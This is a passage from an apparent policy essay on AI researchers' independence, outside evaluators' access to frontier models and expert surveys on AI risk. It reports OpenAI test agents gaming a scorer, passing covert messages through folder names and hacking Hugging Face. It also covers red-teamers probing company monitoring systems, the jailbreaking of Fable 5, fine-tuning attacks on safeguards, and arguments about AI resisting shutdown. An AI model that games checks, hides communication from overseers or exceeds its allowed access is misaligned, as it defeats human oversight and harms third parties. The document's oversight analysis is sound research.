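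For a would-be epistemic community, the main weakness of SB 53 is that it protects employees only when they report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or superiors or colleagues who can act on the problem. It does not cover reports to journalists, scientists at rival companies or scientists abroad. Even the official route inspires little trust. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* cites a survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative in which no respondent from a frontier company was confident that government would understand their concerns and act on them. People with grievances may be more likely to answer such a survey, but a unanimous result is still striking.

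European protection is broader in some respects. The EU's general whistleblower directive protects people who report violations of the AI Act, including contractors and, under certain conditions, people who go to the press. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have also signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European AI Office was due to start enforcing in August 2026, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

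The United States has no equivalent federal law. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would cover contractors and former staff as well as employees. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that he tried to fast-track it in late September 2026 and that it is still pending.

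Better laws would not settle every case. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost no one can prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that other employees will judge for themselves why it happened.

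### Oppenheimer and Sakharov

The nuclear scientists' employer had harsher means of control. J. Robert Oppenheimer directed Los Alamos during the war and then chaired the General Advisory Committee of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which in October 1949 advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. In November 1953 William Borden told the Federal Bureau of Investigation that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. The AEC suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance the next month. In the spring of 1954 a three-member board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, and the AEC's commissioners upheld the decision four to one.

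Some of the charges against Oppenheimer had substance, since he had moved among Communists before the war and admitted lying to wartime security officers. But the board's majority also counted his conduct over the hydrogen bomb against him, so it was punishing him partly for his advice. He kept his post as director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Rabi and Bethe testified for him, and both were advising the White House within four years. The community lost its most famous member and recovered, probably because many of the others had salaries and reputations that the AEC did not control. It is harder to know how many younger scientists learned to keep quiet.

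Andrei Sakharov had less protection. He helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb at the Arzamas-16 weapons laboratory and became a full member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences at 32. When he urged Khrushchev in 1961 not to resume nuclear testing, Khrushchev told him in front of colleagues to leave politics to the politicians. In 1968 his essay on peaceful coexistence and intellectual freedom appeared abroad, and officials barred him from secret work. Five years later, forty members of the Academy signed a letter in *Pravda* condemning him.

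In January 1980, after Sakharov criticised the invasion of Afghanistan, the Soviet government exiled him without trial to Gorky, a city closed to foreigners. The Academy of Sciences never expelled him, but he was still in Gorky when it began its seismic project with the Americans in 1986. Gorbachev let him return to Moscow that December.

State scientists were therefore not generally freer than AI researchers. AI companies can fire a critic and perhaps sue him, but they cannot exile him or keep him out of the whole field. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. Researchers can also move to a competing employer, which Sakharov could not do. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024, saying that safety had taken a back seat to products, and joined Anthropic within weeks.

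American nuclear scientists had one clear advantage over AI researchers, which was that university physicists who advised on testing did not profit when the country built more warheads. An AI researcher who holds equity in their company gains when its models sell, and moving to a rival usually means taking equity there instead. Leaving the industry removes this conflict of interest, but the researcher's inside knowledge soon goes out of date.

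### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026 employees of nearly a dozen AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). A week earlier OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. The statement's website at one point listed 1,171 signatories, and Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, gave a later count of 1,324. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and four of his co-founders; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon.

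The signatories argue that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, after which progress could become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. No company or country wants to slow down alone, and there is no means of slowing everyone down together. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They do not ask for a pause now, and they do not specify the tools, including how anyone would verify a slowdown.

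This restraint widened support. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that people could sign without believing it was time to slow down or endorsing a particular view of the danger. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* cites two signatories who had doubts. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take, and Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred a plan to a panicked response. Adler's arms controllers similarly agreed on a next step while disagreeing about the reasons for it.

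OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter. OpenAI said it agreed with potentially pacing AI development and hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, while Meta declined to comment (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Anthropic publicly supported the letter on the day it appeared, and Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely (Metz and Ghaffary, *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*).

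The federal government had already begun some related work. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes draft standards for new models that the White House had shared with the companies, and an administration proposal for an independent body to vet models. In September, President Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax", then on the 29th signed a voluntary accord with AI executives on frontier-model safety. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. None of these steps commits the government to the international effort the signatories requested.

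### Independence or company interest

Because employers approved of the letter, it is weak evidence that researchers are independent. Signing carried little risk for people whose chief executive or chief scientist had signed too. A slowdown that binds everyone would also suit the leading companies, because no rival could overtake them while they took precautions. In 2024, by contrast, the current OpenAI employees who signed "A Right to Warn", which criticised their employers, did so anonymously. Two years later, the company's chief scientist put his name at the top of a letter that made a request of the government instead.

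Foreign governments have a further reason for doubt. Willison reports that Amodei, in a statement on open-weight models that same summer, warned that authoritarian governments could build more powerful AI than the United States. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that an American company with such views wants AI to develop at a pace that keeps America ahead. But a self-interested proposal can still be good. PSAC favoured a test halt partly to preserve an American lead, and the Soviet Union also wanted a halt.

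Cases in which employees and employers want different things are more informative. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reports that earlier in 2026 hundreds of employees signed "We Will Not Be Divided", a letter urging their companies to refuse the Pentagon's demands to use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* says both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept an arrangement that Anthropic had rejected. The letter is better evidence that company staff can act independently, because the employees were asking their employers to give up business in a way that would benefit a rival. However, it concerned the ethics of using AI and required no technical finding.

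"Pacing the Frontier" shows that senior researchers at competing companies share a concern and a near-term policy aim, which is part of what makes an epistemic community, but it contains little that a sceptical government could check. A joint statement that a particular model had failed a safety test and should not be released would be more persuasive, because the developer would lose revenue and outside scientists could ask to see the results.

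## Who outside the companies can study the most advanced models

Hans Bethe could study weapons data while working at a university because he had a security clearance and a consultancy at Los Alamos. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) granted clearances and could withdraw them, as it did with Oppenheimer, but it did not have final authority over who studied its work. Bethe's 1958 panel on halting nuclear tests got the data it needed even though the AEC's chairman disliked the idea.

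AI companies mostly decide for themselves which outsiders may examine an unreleased model, for how long, and what they may publish. Scientists who aren't invited can try to build a comparable model or study what the companies have released.

### The computing gap

Building a comparable model is out of reach for almost every university, mainly because of the cost of computing. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, and it follows from four quantities:

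training compute = number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's top speed that it achieves in practice, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Suppose a university group has sole use of 64 advanced chips for a year, each with a top speed of 10^15 operations a second and a utilisation of 40 per cent. Each chip then performs 4×10^14 operations a second. A year has about 3.15×10^7 seconds, so the group can perform 64 × 4×10^14 × 3.15×10^7, or about 8×10^23, floating-point operations (FLOP).

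The group would need about 124 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, the level at which California's SB 53 starts to apply. A company with 100,000 of the same chips could reach it in about a month. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100s, which are about as fast as the group's chips. It reports that the total has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and at that rate a university that doubled its cluster every year would still fall further behind.

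Governments have tried to narrow the gap with public computing schemes. In 2024, the US National Science Foundation began piloting a National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers time on shared machines. Some of the support comes from AI companies, including ones whose models the researchers may want to criticise. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol has 5,448 advanced chips. By the same formula, a project using the whole machine for a year could reach about 7×10^25 FLOP, but many projects have to share it.

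These schemes are more useful for studying models than for building them, because running an existing model takes far less computing power than training one. But public computers do not help researchers study a model that its developer keeps private.

### What each level of access lets an outsider test

The conclusions outsiders can draw about a model depend on how much access they have to it. The table lists five levels of access and gives an example of a safety claim that becomes testable at each level.

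| Access | What an outsider can do | A claim they can test |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Send requests and read the replies | The product refuses to help with a cyberattack |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen examples | The refusals survive an attempt to train them away |
| Weights (the trained parameters) | Run the model without the company's filters and examine its internal computation | The model lacks a dangerous ability, even when nothing blocks it |
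| Training data | Search what the model learned from | The developer removed dangerous material, and the test questions were not in the data |
| Internal checkpoints (copies saved during training) | Compare the model at successive stages | Training did not make the model more deceptive |

Most outside researchers have only the first level of access. A good result at that level can be misleading, because a model that refuses a request may still be able to carry it out. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a widely used OpenAI model, by training it on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents. Someone who had only chatted with the model would have missed how weak the safeguards were.

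Some safety claims are about the company as much as the model. For example, AI companies monitor their own agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks by themselves) for signs of misbehaviour, using software that customers never see. METR reports that one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had similar results at Anthropic in March 2026. Both companies had presumably tested these systems themselves, so the findings are good evidence that outsiders with internal access notice things that staff miss.

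Reading a company's own safety report is a weaker check. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses part of an Anthropic report from February 2026, notes that the company relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey. METR had seen some of that evidence through other work with Anthropic, but most readers had to trust the company's summary.

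AI developers are publishing less about their models. Stanford HAI counted 95 notable models in 2025. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of them and open-sourced it for only four. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter count or training data size for several of their largest models.

Even researchers who use only the public interface risk losing their accounts or, in principle, being sued, because testing a safeguard usually means trying to make a model break the company's rules. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to ban or sue people who do this research in good faith. Anthropic has since made a narrower offer, inviting security researchers to report ways around one model's cyber safeguards. A full safe harbour would protect academics and place little burden on companies,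 but it would not give academics more access to the model.

### Restricted releases in 2026

In 2026 access also came to depend on the US government. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners, for defensive work. An ordinary academic could therefore test how often Fable 5 refused requests, but not what the underlying model could do without the safeguards.

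Three days later the government ordered Anthropic to block every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using both versions. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered the company's foreign employees and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut both down for everyone.

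A report by Amazon researchers led to the suspension. They had got Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same code. This is the account of a company that had a great deal of money at stake in the dispute. No independent scientist could repeat the comparison during the suspension, because Fable 5 was unavailable.

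The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later. It had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to the German broadcaster DW.

The suspension was short, but it matters for any expert community that hopes to be international. Nuclear secrecy had also divided scientists by nationality, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 shut out even British physicists who had worked on the wartime bomb. An AI company's safety team can include people from many countries, and the government cut some of them off from the newest models overnight with a single letter.

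### The case for open-weight models

Scientists can avoid many of these obstacles by studying open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and examine. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in late 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. Anyone who waits a few months can therefore study roughly the same capabilities at the third level of the table without a company's permission. Anthropic's comparison is consistent with this, since the models that matched Fable 5 on the reported vulnerabilities included Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which publishes the weights of its Kimi models.

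Open weights also suit an international community. Researchers in Beijing and Boston can run the same test on identical copies of a model and compare results, which they cannot do with a model that one of them is forbidden to use.

Open-weight models are less helpful when a question concerns one particular model or company. Two models with similar test scores can behave quite differently, so a finding about Kimi may not hold for Claude. Researchers who download the weights also cannot see what happened during training. Some of the most worrying behaviour occurs inside companies, in models that the public has never used, as happened with OpenAI agents in July 2026.

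### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. The agents should have been isolated from one another, but they shared a store of software packages, and some discovered they could leave messages in it by creating folders with long names.

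The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They did not use the method because they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them. Hundreds of agents then worked together on ways to fool the scorer. About 700 joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find out how the scorer worked.

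*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days that three outside researchers spent at OpenAI in late July and August. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They took no fee, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the data.

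OpenAI initially planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice. By the end they had more than 70,000 messages and files, about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers. To check how complete the transcripts were without relying on OpenAI's word, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the message board.

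The investigators could not query the unreleased model that made up about 95 per cent of the attackers. OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from accessing the model as well. The investigators also had no direct access to OpenAI's computer systems and had to ask for each set of data.

Their agreement with OpenAI left out several of the most important questions: whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether OpenAI's remedies would work. OpenAI also set the period they could examine, which excluded similar message boards that agents had used since May and a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had said a full investigation of causes could take weeks or months.

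The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also made up about 5 per cent of the attackers. Wijk and colleagues found that the model made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. The instruments Bethe's panel used were also imperfect, but they had no part in the events they measured.

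OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, and it allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators say the cuts removed nothing important to their conclusions, except in cases they point out. They also admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their choices about wording and redactions.

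METR has reported similar pressure before. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that METR depends on good relations with the companies and that this made it slower to contest redactions.

OpenAI used the findings in its report on the incident, and on 30 September METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony about it. So both the company under investigation and the Senate treated METR as competent to establish what had happened. Critics objected to the terms OpenAI had set. One commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, asked for the kind of access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates US air crashes.

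Technical authority requires more than this, because governments that disagree with each other have to accept the findings. A Chinese scientist could read the report but could not check it against the full transcripts. In this respect the investigation was closer to an internal review that a company had allowed outsiders to write than to the Geneva conference of 1958, where both sides could argue over the same measurements.

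### Embedded evaluators

The incident helped persuade companies to let outsiders stay longer. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators with access similar to its employees', and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. At the end of the month the companies that signed the White House accord agreed to independent outside assessment.

Anthropic's first choice of evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, was not very independent. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two companies already ran a joint business group and that Anthropic would pay for the evaluation. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a company with which they have other significant business.

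Anthropic's October agreement with METR was stronger. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions but cannot veto findings about risks, and METR may publicly question a redaction as long as it does not reveal what was removed. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, so Anthropic seems to have conceded some of that control.

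Anthropic has created three tiers of access for outside evaluators. METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest, where evaluators study a narrow question and need approval to publish.

OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November with the research groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out procedures for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and delaying publication. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors can receive source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, depending on what each evaluation needs. This access would cover the last two levels of the table, which outsiders rarely see.

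But OpenAI decides much of the access each group gets. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months to examine, among other things, whether training gave models a reason to work secretly against their developers. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for security or intellectual property reasons and will choose which employees Apollo may interview. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised.

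Apollo secured some useful protections. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms that bar OpenAI from demanding a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and still concludes that it breaks Altman's promise. Both judgements seem right, because the agreements give outsiders more than they had in July, when three investigators arrived for a two-day visit, but the employee-level access of September has become a set of separate deals.

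Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators (*AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni also said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators will learn less from them, even when they work in the same office.

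Money is less of a problem for METR than for most evaluators, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026 and does not charge companies for its assessments. Smaller groups may find it harder to refuse a company's money. METR still needs the companies to give it access to their models, and no law requires them to. The simplest remedy would be for a public authority to grant evaluators a right of access that companies cannot withdraw, combined with a duty to publish the evaluators' findings and note anything withheld.

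The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have named are American or British, which leaves a gap in access between countries. Soviet physicists could argue with Americans about a test ban without working inside Los Alamos, because seismometers far from the laboratories recorded evidence of nuclear tests. Most of the comparable evidence about frontier models is on the companies' own servers.

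## What AI experts agree and disagree on about risk

Even if every AI company opened its servers to outside scientists, those scientists would still have to agree on what the evidence meant. AI researchers now disagree about how capable AI systems will become and how soon, whether such systems could escape human control, how much harm that would do, and what governments should do about it. A researcher's position on one of these questions does not determine their position on the others. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, doubts that current methods will lead to human-level AI, yet in 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models.

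Much of the public argument combines the disputes into one number, the probability that AI will wipe out humanity, which researchers half-jokingly call "p(doom)". That number also depends on what someone expects governments to do. A researcher who thinks AI is extremely dangerous but expects strict regulation may give a lower number than a colleague who thinks it is moderately dangerous and expects no regulation.

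### How surveys put the question

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, runs the best-known surveys of AI researchers. In 2023 it asked researchers who had published AI papers how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which adapts the question for a lecture audience, reports that the researchers' 1,321 answers had a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent.

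The group surveyed researchers again in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. It received 1,580 responses, from about a tenth of the people it contacted. According to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, 1,489 respondents estimated the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, with a median of 10 per cent and a mean of 18 per cent. A quarter of the estimates were 1 per cent or lower and a quarter were 25 per cent or higher. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the commentator Richard Hanania concludes from this spread that the field cannot agree on anything. Researchers do disagree about the number, but engineers in most industries would treat even a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone as a reason to act.

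The median doubled between the two surveys, but people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move a median from 5 to 10 per cent. A bigger problem is that only a tenth of the people contacted replied. If half of those who replied gave a figure of 10 per cent or more, the share of everyone contacted who would do so could in principle be anywhere from 5 to 95 per cent. The 2023 team found that most groups of researchers had replied at similar rates, which makes the extremes unlikely. But a survey team can compare respondents and non-respondents only on things it already knows, such as country or seniority, and it does not know how worried the non-respondents are.

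Wording also affects the answers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the objection that asking for a probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that its 2023 survey asked about such outcomes in four ways, and that the median answer was about 5 per cent for three of the questions and 10 per cent for the fourth. The fourth question asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by a human failure to control AI, which cannot be more probable than extinction or disempowerment caused by AI in any way. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual was inconsistent, but the result suggests that many respondents were giving an impression of danger more than an estimate.

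For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) used an open question instead. In the summer of 2024 they invited nearly 100,000 researchers who had published AI papers to answer, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3 per cent named existential risk and 4 per cent named alignment and control, or getting AI systems to do what people want. More named malicious use (11 per cent), misuse (10 per cent) or misinformation (9 per cent). In answer to a separate question, 87 per cent said that the benefits of AI matched or outweighed the risks. The response rate of 7.6 per cent counts everyone who started the questionnaire, and only about 5 per cent of those invited finished it.

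O'Donovan and colleagues see the 3 per cent figure as a corrective to the attention that extinction gets in politics and the press. It does show that most AI researchers don't think mainly about extinction. But it does not contradict AI Impacts' findings, because a person's greatest worry need not be the worst outcome they consider possible. Someone can put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent and still worry most about fraud, which is already happening. Both teams also had views on the subject before they began. AI Impacts has a long-standing interest in existential risk, while O'Donovan and colleagues regard that interest as a distraction from harms that already affect some people more than others.

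### When human-level AI might arrive

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, instead keeps a standing panel of AI scientists, industry staff, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The panel's views still depend on whom the institute invited and who agreed to join, although a panel has no response rate in the usual sense.

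The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of the panel conducted in April and May 2026. The institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expected year was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

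Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an October 2026 survey by the news site Cybernews, which used a looser definition of AGI as a system that matches a well-trained human on a wide range of intellectual tasks. Of the 103 AI researchers surveyed, 22 per cent said AGI already existed, though 52 per cent said reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small, but much of the gap between "now" and "2050" clearly comes from the definition.

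Even researchers who use the same definition can give inconsistent dates. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, respondents estimated a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but they did not give the same odds to every occupation being fully automatable until 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats such sensitivity to framing as a persistent weakness of expert surveys, and adds that researchers optimistic about their field may be more likely to take part.

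Short-term forecasts are easier to check. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel to predict the longest programming task an AI model could complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of 2026, with length measured by the time a human expert needs. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model. One benchmark is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, but this result suggests that the experts expected slower progress than occurred.

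### Tools and agents

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field emailed 1,090 people who worked in machine learning or had published on it, and 111 took part. They rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". The answers fell into two clusters. Experts in one cluster see AI as a tool that its users control, so they tend to believe that people can switch it off and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Experts in the other expect advanced AI to act as an agent with drives of its own, including self-preservation.

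The experts were almost evenly divided on several statements. For example, 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, and 51 per cent expected self-preservation drives to emerge in advanced systems. But 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17 per cent thought that safety work often wastes time. Some respondents must therefore think both that people overstate these risks and that researchers should be concerned about them.

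Field suggests that sceptics may not know the arguments. Only 21 per cent of his respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. The term refers to the idea that systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. People who knew the term better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that answer. The causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Respondents' opinions also hardly changed after they read short texts, some of which argued that AI is dangerous.

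The sample has other limits. It included about ten safety researchers at most, and most of them came through a fellowship that also funded the study. Experts already interested in AI safety may have been more willing to answer. The two clusters are still useful because they match the positions well-known researchers argue for in public.

### The arguments behind the positions

The table sets out how some of the best-known participants answer each of the four questions.

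| | Capability | Escape from control | Main harm | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell | Could exceed human ability, perhaps within years | Possible, since nobody knows how to prevent it | Loss of human control, possibly extinction | Binding safety requirements |
| Yann LeCun | Language models will not reach human level | Avoidable by design | A few companies controlling what people read | Open research and open models |
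| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | May advance quickly, but use spreads slowly | Ordinary safeguards can contain it | Accidents, misuse and inequality | Make society more resilient |
| Gary Marcus | Language models are not enough | Less pressing than unreliability | Misinformation, crime and misplaced trust | Strong regulation and an international agency |

Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues that AI could escape control because people cannot write down everything they care about, so any goal they give a machine will leave something out. A capable machine will pursue its goal in ways its designers did not foresee, and some of these will damage whatever they left out. A machine can also reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running, so it has a reason to resist being switched off. None of this requires the machine to hate people or be conscious. Hinton adds that there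 are few examples of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, and that digital systems can share what they learn by copying it. Bengio concludes that developers should build systems that explain and predict without pursuing goals of their own.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face supports part of this argument, since OpenAI's agents broke into a real company to get a test result. It is weaker evidence that such systems would resist being switched off, because the agents seem to have focused mainly on the scorer.

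LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, so the disagreement is among the small group that founded the modern field. He argues that the wish to dominate evolved in social animals and does not follow from intelligence, and that engineers could give future machines objectives that include limits on what they may do. He is more worried about who owns the technology, and TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) quotes him as saying that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger".

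LeCun has also offered a mathematical reason to doubt that language models will reach human-level ability. A language model writes one token, or fragment of a word, at a time. If each token has an independent chance *e* of taking the answer off course, and the model can never recover, an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability

(1 − *e*)^*n*

If each token has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, LeCun's formula gives a 37 per cent chance that a 100-token answer is correct, and about a 0.004 per cent chance for 1,000 tokens. The formula is mathematically correct, but its assumptions don't hold for current models, which can check their work and go back over mistakes. A model that usually completes a three-hour programming task has to write far more than 1,000 tokens, so it succeeds much more often than the formula predicts at that error rate. LeCun's other objection, that language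 models do not understand the physical world well enough to plan in it, does not depend on the formula.

Marcus also thinks language models lack something essential. He has argued for years that they fail unpredictably on problems unlike their training examples, and that reliable AI will have to combine them with explicit rules and symbols. He sees this unreliability as a reason to regulate now, because companies are selling systems that people trust too much. In 2023 he told the US Senate that AI needed an international agency. LeCun shares much of his doubt about the technology but opposes much of the regulation he wants.

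In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor separate progress in AI methods from the spread of AI through the economy. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, courts and power companies to be at least as slow to hand decisions to AI, which would give people time to find faults and write rules. They also distinguish intelligence from power, arguing that a system that misreads its instructions badly enough to cause a catastrophe would fail at much smaller tasks first, so nobody would put it in charge of anything important. They oppose keeping powerful models in a few hands, which would create single points of failure, and prefer to strengthen defences such as software security and the screening of DNA orders.

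Narayanan and Kapoor's argument works best for hospitals and power companies. It is much less reassuring about AI companies, which adopt their own models faster than anyone else. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did their damage during testing, before the main model involved had reached any customers. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the attack began with poor isolation between agents, a familiar kind of security failure that engineers know how to fix. The two sides disagree about whether ordinary fixes will keep working as models improve.

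### The intelligence-explosion paper

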